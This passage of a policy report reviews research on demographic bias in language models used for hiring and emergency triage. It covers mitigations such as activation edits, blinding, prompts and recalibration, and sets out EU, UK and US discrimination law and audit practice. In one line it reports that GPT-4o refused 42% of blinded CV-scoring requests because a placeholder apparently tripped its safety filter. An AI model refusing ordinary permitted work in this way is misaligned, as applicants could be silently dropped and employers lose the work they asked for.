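The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when membership of a college's alumni network was the only racial signal in the CVs, although the researchers had found the race direction with other texts. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

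These results are promising, but the test covered only Black and White candidates, men and women, and one occupational field. Age and disability would each need their own direction. An earlier method by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Because the edit requires access to a model's activations, an employer can apply it to an open model that it runs itself but depends on the provider for a commercial model.

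### Do the results hold for newer models?

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 1,336 pairs of CV and job description from Karvonen and Marks's data. Each model favoured women, Black applicants or both in at least one version of the test, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points. About a third of the biases the researchers detected across hiring, loans and university admissions had confidence intervals that included zero, so some individual figures are uncertain.

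The bias therefore appears in more models than Karvonen and Marks tested, but Arcuschin and colleagues did not test the internal edit. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related method, removing demographic directions from three small open models, including Qwen3-8B. The effect did not depend on which data the directions came from. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) applied a similar approach to classifying clinical records and reduced, but did not eliminate, errors caused by irrelevant details. Results from small open models like these are weak evidence of how an edit would affect the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

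### Removing names before the model sees them

Employers can blind CVs without access to the model by using software to replace names with a placeholder. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested this with 60 CVs in Japanese and 12 pairs of male and female names. Across five models, CVs with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with male names. Blinding removed nearly all of this advantage in the four models the researchers could evaluate.

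This was bound to happen if the software found every name, because the male and female versions were then identical. (They still received different scores in 17% of cases, which is a measure of noise.) The test therefore does not show that a model would treat real men's and women's CVs alike, since these differ in more than the name.

The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained a placeholder, apparently because the label for a private person triggered its safety filter. A neutral label such as "Candidate 17" might avoid this. Employers should check for refusals before relying on blinding, because applicants could otherwise be dropped from the process unnoticed.

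### Blinding and prompts in emergency triage

In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews compared blinding with two added prompt instructions, one to judge only clinical severity and ignore demographics, and the other to reason step by step. The table shows each model's agreement with the nurses' ratings, followed by its flip rate. Agreement is 1 if the ratings always match and 0 if they match no better than chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

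| Model | Standard prompt | Fairness instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.598; 11.7% | 0.601; 11.7% | 0.006; 11.6% | 0.584; 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.458; 9.9% | 0.417; 38.1% | 0.268; 46.9% | 0.417; 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.535; 12.0% | 0.510; 11.3% | 0.359; 57.5% | 0.446; 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.496; 12.7% | 0.431; 34.3% | 0.366; 46.9% | 0.456; 13.5% |
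| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.436; 43.8% | 0.372; 48.9% | −0.017; 63.9% | 0.208; 63.5% |

Blinding worked best for Gemini, whose flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% with little loss of agreement. DeepSeek's flip rate hardly changed, but its flips no longer put women at a disadvantage, as the ratio of women to men rated less urgent fell from 2.15 to 1.00. The remaining flips are noise, which blinding cannot remove. Blinding made Nemotron less stable and much less accurate.

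The blinded records also lacked the patient's age, which probably explains part of the lost accuracy. When Young and Matthews removed the name and sex but kept the age in a follow-up test, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They conclude that part of the bias against women comes from the age information.

The follow-up is weak evidence for this conclusion. It compared the rating of each blinded record with the original rating, which DeepSeek had based on a record that stated the patient's sex. The ratio of 1.25 may therefore partly reflect bias in the original ratings. If both versions of a patient's record had been blinded, they would have had the same age and text, so age could not have caused a difference in their ratings.

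A hospital has good reason to keep the age in any case. Sex is harder, because removing it could endanger a patient who may need a pregnancy test. A hospital could hide sex by default and show it only for complaints where it matters, but someone would have to decide which ones those are. Chest pain is difficult because sex affects the risk of heart disease, but DeepSeek and Gemini also showed their largest gaps for that complaint.

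The internal edit would raise the same problem. If it worked as intended in a medical model, the model would treat every patient as halfway between a man and a woman.

### Proxies survive blinding

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can infer from CVs without names. The researchers generated 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore, then created 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The qualifications stayed the same.

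Models could identify applicants' ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could recognise ethnicity from languages alone. Its score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with school activities added and 0.98 with all four types of information. Human volunteers did about as well, so this kind of blinding would not hide an applicant's background from a recruiter either.

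The added details also affected the results. Across 18 models, the gap between the most and least successful groups averaged about six percentage points, both in direct comparisons with the original CV and in how often a group reached the top score. Chance alone would produce some gap between the top and bottom of eight groups, but the models broadly agreed on the order. Chinese and Caucasian applicants tended to rank highest, and Malay and Indian applicants lowest.

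Some of the details may be relevant to a job, since membership in a robotics club can suggest technical skill. But when the CVs differed only in the language listed, all four models tested picked the version with Chinese most often, although none of the jobs required it. Tan and colleagues chose strongly stereotyped details, so the gaps could be smaller for ordinary CVs.

Wording can also act as a proxy for gender. Keita and colleagues measured the effects of names, titles and pronouns separately from those of gendered descriptions. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, so removing them would leave between two fifths and two thirds of it. The remaining gap may be smaller with real CVs, because the researchers added the gendered descriptions themselves.

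In medicine, much of the information that can act as a proxy is hard to remove. Triage software could leave out a patient's insurance, one of the details Zhang tested. But if it left out a patient's need for an interpreter, staff might not arrange one.

### Telling the model to be fair

Anyone can add a fairness instruction to a prompt at almost no cost, but the effects vary widely. In EQUITRIAGE, such an instruction lowered Gemini's ratio of women to men rated less urgent from 1.34 to 1.10 without reducing accuracy. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12.

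With GPT-4.1 Nano, the instruction reversed the bias and made it larger. Per 1,000 pairs, the model rated about five more women than men as less urgent under the standard prompt, and about 42 more men than women with the instruction (calculated from the published flip rate and ratio). Young and Matthews suggest that such instructions may draw a model's attention to the characteristics it should ignore.

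The Japanese hiring study tested an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender. The advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

Telling a model to ignore demographics can also change its accuracy. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, this instruction raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63.4% to 73.4%. The paper calls this anomalous and does not treat it as a real gain in ability. An organisation that adds such an instruction should recheck the model's accuracy as well as its bias.

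The wording of the job advertisement in the prompt can also affect bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that inclusive wording led some models to favour non-White candidates, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. Employers can edit their advertisements but have to test the new wording with the model they use.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

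In EQUITRIAGE, step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because the model placed 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Young and Matthews think the models listed possible risks and then treated each one as a reason for urgency. Extraction errors could also have contributed, since software that extracts a rating from a long answer can pick up the wrong number.

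*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa et al., 2026) appears to show the opposite. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published diagnostic puzzles, varying each patient's race and sex and providing either a description of the images or the images themselves. With a basic prompt, they found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. They found four when they told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none with step-by-step reasoning.

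However, the study made 288 comparisons without correcting for their number. At the 5% level, about 14 would look significant by chance, and the study found 14. There may therefore have been no bias for the reasoning to remove. The uneven split between prompts is also less surprising than it looks, because the comparisons overlap. For example, one unusually low result for Black women affects three comparisons with women of other races and one with Black men. The researchers did not test directly whether the gaps differed between prompts.

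The two studies also measured different things. Suppose a model diagnoses one case correctly only when the patient is Black and another only when the patient is White. Its accuracy is the same for both groups, even though the diagnosis changed with race in both cases. A flip rate would detect this, but the measure used in the radiology study would not.

The models and tasks may also matter. GPT-5 normally reasons before it answers, so the extra instruction may have changed little, whereas the triage study used models without built-in reasoning. Reasoning can also help to find the correct diagnosis, while urgency is partly a matter of judgement.

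Asking for a brief explanation did not help in the Singapore study either. The average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in direct comparisons, but the effect varied between models, with no clear direction. Overall, the evidence does not support step-by-step reasoning as a general remedy for bias.

### Structured scoring

Structured scoring breaks a decision into smaller questions, such as whether a CV shows three years of relevant experience. A simple program can then add up the points. This leaves less room for a general impression, which a name or an irrelevant opinion can influence.

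There is little direct evidence that changing a model's prompt reduces bias against protected groups. In the closest test, Mao and colleagues tried to stop models from giving lower scores to candidates who were cautious about AI. They changed the prompts, in part to make the models base each score on evidence relevant to the job. This reduced the bias, but some settings gave unstable results or overcorrected.

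Structured scoring also depends on accurate answers to the smaller questions. In the test by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3's checklist missed most of the gaps. A score based on a checklist like that could be equally inaccurate for everyone.

### Combining answers for both versions of a case

An organisation can also run each case twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and combine the two answers, for example by averaging two scores out of 100. A man and a woman with otherwise identical records then get the same result, apart from noise, because the calculation uses the same two prompts for both. Comparing two CVs in both orders can cancel out order effects in the same way.

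Triage levels are harder to combine. Young and Matthews propose using the more common of the two ratings, but if the ratings differ, neither is more common. A cautious hospital could use the more urgent rating. With DeepSeek, about 82 of 1,000 women and 38 of 1,000 men would then move to a more urgent level, so more patients would compete for urgent care.

Running every case twice doubles the cost of using the model, and covering every combination of two sexes and four racial groups takes eight runs. Proxies for sex or race, such as hobbies, remain in every version. The method can also remove a difference that is medically correct, for instance by averaging a woman's risk of an ectopic pregnancy with a man's risk of zero.

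Another option is to recalibrate the scores for each group. Using past outcomes, a hospital could fit a separate curve for women and men that converts a score s into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

The values of a and b would differ between the groups, which requires reliable outcome data and open use of the protected characteristic. It would also have done little to reduce DeepSeek's bias in triage, because the model's ratings already corresponded to almost the same admission rates for women and men.

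### The measures compared

| Measure | Who can apply it | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training data | Developer | Removing one source had mixed effects | Expensive, hard to predict |
| Preference training | Developer, or user of an open model | Can reduce stereotypes | May hide or reverse a bias |
| Internal edit | Developer, or user of an open model | Hiring gaps fell below 2.5 points in four models | Up to 3.7 points of accuracy; may remove medically useful information |
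| Blinding | Any user | Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% | Proxies remain; medicine may need the removed details |
| Fairness instruction | Any user | Helped Gemini, hardly changed DeepSeek | Can reverse a bias or make answers less stable |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Any user | Harmful in triage, no clear benefit in radiology | Can reduce accuracy sharply |
| Structured scoring | Any user | Reduced a bias about attitudes to AI | Little evidence for protected groups; can overcorrect |
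| Combining swapped versions | Any user | Removes the direct effect of the swapped detail by design | At least twice the running cost; proxies remain |
| Recalibration by group | User with outcome data | Would have changed little for DeepSeek | Treats groups differently on purpose |

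## What does the law forbid, and who is liable?

Most discrimination law is older than language models but still applies to them. Courts developed its tests for people with motives and for written rules, whereas a language model has no motives, follows no readable rule and may decide the same case differently the next time. The European Union and the United States handle this very differently, mainly because intent is irrelevant in EU discrimination law but often required in US law.

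### Direct discrimination by a system without motives

A counterfactual audit comes close to the EU's legal test for direct discrimination, because it compares two applications that differ only in the name, and these are about as comparable as cases can be. The test doesn't require a motive, so a model's lack of motives doesn't prevent a finding of discrimination.

The variation in the model's answers is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, a model advances a borderline applicant 60% of the time under name A and 50% of the time under name B. It therefore rejects 50 out of 100 such applicants with B-names, but would have rejected only 40 if they had A-names. The name accounts for about ten of the 50 rejections, but nobody can tell which ten. If a court required each applicant to show that the name had probably caused her rejection, all 50 could lose, even though the group was clearly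 disadvantaged.

EU rules on evidence reduce this problem. Xenidis explains that a claimant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. An audit of the employer's own system would be strong evidence of this kind, while an audit of the same model with another prompt would be weaker because results depend so much on the prompt. Xenidis also reports that some national courts demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden of proof. It is hard to predict what judges will accept, since Hacker and colleagues found hardly any case law on AI and discrimination in 2024.

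Penalising a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity, normally counts as indirect discrimination. It counts as direct discrimination if a court considers the proxy "inextricably" linked to the characteristic. A name typical of one ethnic group probably meets this test, but it is less clear whether a dialect or a list of languages does. Whether discrimination is direct or indirect matters because direct discrimination is much harder to justify. At work, it is usually lawful only if the characteristic is a genuine requirement of the job.

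### Indirect discrimination without a visible rule

Anyone who claims indirect discrimination has to identify a neutral rule or practice that causes the disadvantage. An applicant can easily do this when an advertisement demands flawless German, but it is much harder when a model has produced a score from thousands of small influences that nobody wrote down.

Hacker and colleagues suggest treating the whole system as the neutral practice. They compare it to a nightclub's use of bouncers, which is neutral in general even if some bouncers discriminate. A court could then examine the system's overall effect on a protected group without asking how it reached each decision.

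The employer could still argue that the system serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Finding qualified staff is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument would depend on how well the tool works. Claimants could point out that models differ widely in accuracy and bias on the same task, which makes it harder for the employer to argue that it needed this model.

### Biased output that the directives do not reach

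Much biased output never leads to an identifiable decision. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes found discrimination without such a decision. In the *Feryn* case, a company director said publicly that the firm would not recruit "immigrants", and in a later case a speaker on the radio ruled out hiring gay people. Both statements could count as direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward.

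Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from these cases. The statement must have a real link to an employer's recruitment policy, a decisive influence on hiring, and an audience. A general chatbot's statement "do not hire gay people" would usually fail the first two. It might still be harassment if it violates someone's dignity and creates a hostile environment, but milder stereotypes and skewed portrayals generally do not. A care summary that understates a woman's needs would therefore probably be unlawful only if it affected the care she gets.

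The directives also protect only certain groups in certain areas. Xenidis notes that they do not cover age, disability, religion or sexual orientation in the purchase of goods and services. Poverty is not a protected ground either. Some of the largest effects in the medical audits concerned homeless patients and patients with low incomes, who could rely on the directives only if the bias also put a protected group at a disadvantage. National law goes further in several countries.

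Most of the directives also do not fully recognise discrimination based on a combination of grounds. In the CV experiment by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 penalised Black men, but the penalty nearly disappeared when CVs were compared by race alone. A court that examined race and sex separately could miss such a penalty.

### Who is liable, and who can prove it?

Hacker and colleagues hold the organisation that uses a system responsible for its bias, even bias the organisation did not notice. They justify this by an old principle that whoever benefits from a tool should also bear the losses it causes. An employer therefore cannot defend itself by blaming OpenAI or a software vendor.

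It is less clear whether the provider is liable under non-discrimination law, although the bias often comes from its training data or post-training. Hacker and colleagues propose that victims should be able to sue either the provider or the employer for the full amount, and that the two should then divide the cost according to fault. This makes sense because an employer cannot retrain a commercial model, and a provider has less reason to retrain it if it pays nothing.

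Few victims get far with a claim, because applicants seldom know that a model rejected them and cannot see how it treated anyone else. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Some national equality bodies can sue without an individual victim, as a Belgian one did in *Feryn*, but others lack this power. Equality bodies would be in the best position to bring such cases, since bias in a language model usually shows only across many decisions.

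### The AI Act: which uses count as high-risk?

Unlike discrimination law, the EU's AI Act of 2024 makes companies prepare and control certain systems before anyone has complained. It also binds providers established outside the EU that sell there (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses and covers most of the decisions this report discusses. In employment, it includes tools that filter applications, evaluate candidates, influence promotion or dismissal, or monitor performance. In public services, it includes tools that assess eligibility for essential benefits and health care, sort emergency calls, triage emergency patients or help examine asylum claims. Medical software can also be high-risk if EU product law treats it as a device that needs an outside assessment. An AI scribe that only drafts notes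 may not be high-risk under either Annex III or the device rule.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, and some must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. Xenidis warns that meeting these duties does not guarantee compliance with discrimination law. The act lets a provider accept some remaining risk, but an applicant who suffers discrimination has a claim even if that risk seemed very small beforehand.

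A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares someone else's assessment. The provider decides whether this exception applies, and authorities may ask for its reasoning but need not. A CV scorer would probably not qualify, because the exception never covers systems that profile people. A tool that summarises asylum interviews might qualify, even though an omission in the summary could affect the decision.

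According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's draft guidance says that providers of general-purpose models should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the stricter duties. An employer that even so uses a general chatbot to score CVs may take on the provider's duties itself, because Article 25 of the act assigns them to whoever gives a system a high-risk purpose. Many employers who paste CVs into a chatbot probably don't know this.

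### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force, with wider permission to use sensitive data in bias tests |
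| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, benefits and asylum |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If a supplier puts a CV screening tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged tool indefinitely without those duties applying. This exemption may not last long for products based on language models, because suppliers often replace the underlying model. A new model seems like a significant change, but a supplier could argue that the product's design has stayed the same.

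The European Union also clarified that equality bodies can obtain AI Act documentation through national market surveillance authorities. This won't help them much at first, because providers don't have to produce most of the relevant documents until the duties for high-risk systems take effect.

### When may testers use sensitive data?

A company cannot compare outcomes for ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to which group. EU data protection law places special restrictions on the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. These special restrictions do not cover sex and age, so testing for sex or age bias is legally simpler.

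The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data for finding and correcting bias. Xenidis criticised this limit in 2025. A new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models, but only where the data are strictly necessary. Those who use the data must also protect them, record why they were needed and delete them once the bias has been corrected.

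They must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would do. Such data are often enough for a counterfactual audit, because the auditor can invent the names. But they would not show how a tool treats an employer's real applicants, whose schools, career breaks and writing styles differ in ways no one thought to invent. The permission is most useful for testing how a tool treats those applicants.

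One condition is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, so an employer that sent applicants' ethnicity to an outside auditor or a commercial model might break the rule. For anyone other than the provider of a high-risk system, Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it.

### Limits on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. There are exceptions, such as when a person has given explicit consent, but even then people can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

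In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm every result. A bank had refused a loan because of a credit score from another company, and the court treated the score itself as the automated decision because the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a CV score could count as a decision if recruiters nearly always follow it. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly, so a recruiter's presence alone is weak evidence that the recruiter made the decision.

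People subject to such decisions also have a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit company told her little more than her score, and what it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that a company must explain which data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. Telling people how much different data would have changed the result may be enough.

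That is essentially a counterfactual test for one person, and it suits a credit formula better than a language model. If the model changes 9% of its decisions when nothing in the prompt changes, a single rerun with different data cannot show what changed the decision. An honest explanation would require running both versions many times. If the company claims that its method is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority can examine it and decide how much the person may see.

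### Where Britain and the Council of Europe differ

British law uses similar tests for direct and indirect discrimination, but also requires public authorities to consider equality before they act. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached that requirement by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. The same argument could apply to the Home Office's asylum tools, whose trial was too small to compare most nationalities.

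Britain's rules on automated decisions have moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more such decisions, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, offers broader protection in one respect, because the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds. The list ends with "other status", so a person could argue that it covers homelessness or poverty. The convention binds states, which makes it more useful against a benefits agency than against a private employer. The Council's 2024 convention on AI adds duties to document systems that significantly affect human rights, so that people can challenge their use. Xenidis points out that this convention starts from people's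 rights, whereas the AI Act starts from a list of risky uses.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

The most important US case is against a software company rather than an employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its hiring software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

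Federal employment law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday was not hiring Mobley. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin still let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A company that takes over a traditional part of hiring from employers, such as rejecting applicants, can share their liability. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together.

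The agent theory distinguishes software that takes part in a decision from software that stores or sorts information as the employer directs. Under this theory, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable. A language model that scores applicants by its own interpretation of their CVs seems much closer to taking part in the decision, so vendors of generative tools could also be liable.

On 22 June 2026, Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss newer parts of the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports three main points:

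- Applicants outside California can use the state's discrimination law, even for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there.
- The plaintiffs can argue that the software used proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, in violation of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act.
- The claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants fails, because the plaintiffs did not follow the correct procedure to add it.

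Workday had argued that California law did not apply. At the earlier hearing, Judge Lin called this position "odd" because it might expose the company to the laws of every state and of countries around the world, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

None of this shows that Workday's software discriminates, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the software caused unequal results and that it, not the employers' own criteria, caused the rejections. Claims Journal quotes Workday as saying that its tools make no hiring decisions and look "only at job qualifications". Even if that is accurate, the tools could still discriminate, because a qualification or a career break can act as a proxy for a protected trait.

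The case also shows little about generative AI itself. The reported claims concern screening and recommendations, and none depends on whether the software generates text. The case matters for language models because of the rule on vendors.

### The federal retreat and the states

Under US law, liability for discrimination can rest on disparate treatment, which requires a discriminatory motive, or disparate impact, which does not. To prove disparate impact, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes unequal results. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the claimant can respond that a less harmful alternative existed. Congress wrote this procedure into Title VII in 1991. It also let claimants challenge a decision process as a whole if they cannot separate its parts, a rule well suited to claims about language models.

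In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the employment commission's withdrawal of the four-fifths rule continued this policy. Neither the president nor an agency can repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But they lose the help of federal investigators, who can demand records from an employer before any trial.

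This retreat may matter more for software than for human recruiters. If a model gives lower scores to Black names without the employer knowing, that would be a fairly clear case of direct discrimination in the EU. In the United States, it is hard to say whose motive a court should examine, so disparate impact may be the only practical claim. If the employer learns of the bias and keeps using the tool, that knowledge could help prove intent.

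Bias against majority groups also carries legal risk. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that members of these groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof in discrimination cases. A man rejected because a model favours female names could therefore rely on the same law as a woman in the opposite situation.

State laws also differ on whether discrimination requires intent. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for those groups. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in personnel decisions. A Texas law that took effect the same day bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and an unequal outcome alone does not prove intent. A CV screener with an unintended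 bias could therefore violate Illinois law without violating the Texas AI law, though federal law applies in both states.

Colorado went furthest in 2024, with a law that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment and health care. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 after strong opposition from industry. Companies operating there need to check the current text, because later changes could affect its duties and dates.

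A 2024 federal rule specific to health care forbids hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes AI. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. These two duties took effect on 1 May 2025. The previous administration issued the rule, so its effect depends on whether the current one keeps and enforces it. The rule also fits language models imperfectly, because the output of a model that reads free text can depend on a patient's race even if no field in the record states it.

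### Should unequal outcomes be enough?

The case for liability without intent goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and test scores for jobs that people without them did well, which excluded far more Black than White applicants. The Supreme Court held that such requirements are unlawful unless they relate to the job, whatever the employer's motive. The argument seems even stronger for language models, because they have no motives. The employer can also test the model or choose another, but applicants cannot inspect it. If the law punished only intent, employers would have a reason not to test for bias, since without testing they could not knowingly use a biased tool.

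Opponents reply that unequal outcomes do not prove unfair treatment. Groups can differ in training, experience or which jobs they apply for, so a fair test may still select them at different rates. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal selection rates may even them out by treating individuals differently because of their race. Developers could face the same pressure. Several research teams suspect that post-training caused some models to favour Black and female applicants. If so, that would be an example of what these opponents fear.

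In the US, Title VII already bars the crudest form of adjustment, since employers may not alter employment test results or use different cut-offs because of race or sex. An employer that finds a disparity therefore has to look for a better tool or show that the present one measures something the job requires. This answers much of the objection in principle, but defending a tool in court is expensive, and a small firm may prefer to settle or quietly adjust its hiring numbers.

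The objection is weak when two applications differ only in the applicant's name, but much stronger for proxies such as the employment gaps at issue in *Mobley*. A gap may reflect an illness unrelated to the job, or it may mean that the applicant lacks recent experience the job requires.

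## How do organisations and regulators check systems in use?

Discrimination law mostly helps people after a system has treated them unfairly, and only if they can prove it. Organisations can find a problem earlier by checking a system before they buy it and for as long as they use it. There is good evidence that some of these checks detect bias, but very little that they reduce discrimination.

| Check | Evidence of effect |
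|---|---|
| Questions to the provider | Recommended by regulators |
| Impact assessment | Required for some uses, effect on bias unknown |
| Test on the organisation's own cases | Has revealed bias, for example in care summaries |
| Monitoring by group | Has revealed gaps that overall averages hid |
| Audit by a regulator | British providers agreed to change their practices |
| Compulsory published audit | Few employers in New York published one |
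| Public register | Shows that a system exists, rarely how it treats people |

### Before the purchase

The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) divides the life of a system into nine phases, from the first analysis to retirement. The EDPS advises EU institutions to evaluate the risks before they commit any money, by estimating how likely and how severe each possible harm is. In the sample grid, a very severe harm counts as a very high risk even when it is unlikely, so a low error rate alone would not make a tool acceptable for asylum decisions. If an institution cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, the EDPS advises it to look for another solution.

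Buyers should ask where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for different groups, and what biases and limits the provider knows of. The fictional institution that turned down the CV-scoring tool had read documentation on these points. Even if the tool improved, the EDPS would expect the institution to explain the scoring to applicants and let them contest a rejection.

The institution wants clear signs that the risk of bias has been "eliminated", but no test can show this. A more practical condition would set a maximum gap between groups and require a test large enough to detect a gap of that size.

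The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2024), Britain's data protection regulator, has published questions for organisations that buy recruitment tools. It wants recruiters to see test results and evidence that the provider acted on them. Recruiters should also check the contract, because some providers have tried to pass all responsibility for data protection to them. If the product is based on a language model, the buyer should ask which model it uses and whether the provider will announce a change.

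### What the two impact assessments ask

European law has two kinds of impact assessment. A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is compulsory when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. The AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for some high-risk systems. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) explains the FRIA for equality bodies, the public bodies that promote equal treatment and support victims of discrimination.

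| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How could this use of personal data harm people? | How could this use of the system harm people's fundamental rights? |
| Content | Risks, measures to reduce them, trade-offs between privacy and other interests | How, how long and how often the system will run, who is affected, specific harms, human oversight, complaints, plans if harm occurs |
| Who must do it | Any organisation responsible for high-risk use of personal data | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance tools |

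Private employers do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), even though recruitment tools are on the high-risk list. The remaining assessment is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which can cover discrimination if the employer chooses to examine it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by European digital rights groups, argues that most organisations concentrate on data security in their DPIAs.

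Since July 2026, organisations can refer to their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) where the DPIA already meets the same duty. This avoids duplicate work, but EDRi fears that some will use it to skip the FRIA's wider questions. Shrishak and Pénicaud see a similar danger in the questionnaire that the European Commission's AI Office has to design, because an authority could complete it without saying which groups it tested or how.

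Organisations begin both assessments before the system is in use, so the assessments mostly record what they expect. A council could write that a summary tool might understate women's needs, but it would have to compare summaries to find out whether the tool does. FRIAs have no track record yet because the duty to carry them out starts in December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

### Testing the system on real work

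Providers test their products for many customers at once. The EDPS therefore tells institutions to regularly run their own tests with material that resembles their work.

In the speech recognition example, translation staff noticed that the software made more errors with some accents. The institution consulted the developer and concluded that the training data contained too little speech in those accents. Because the errors were systematic, it considered refining the system with its own recordings. It also planned to run the software on its own computers and hire an outside auditor.

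The example is invented, so it cannot show that the approach works. Rickman's study of care summaries is better evidence because it found bias by testing real records. A council could repeat that test with any tool that accepts text, running each case several times to allow for random variation in the output.

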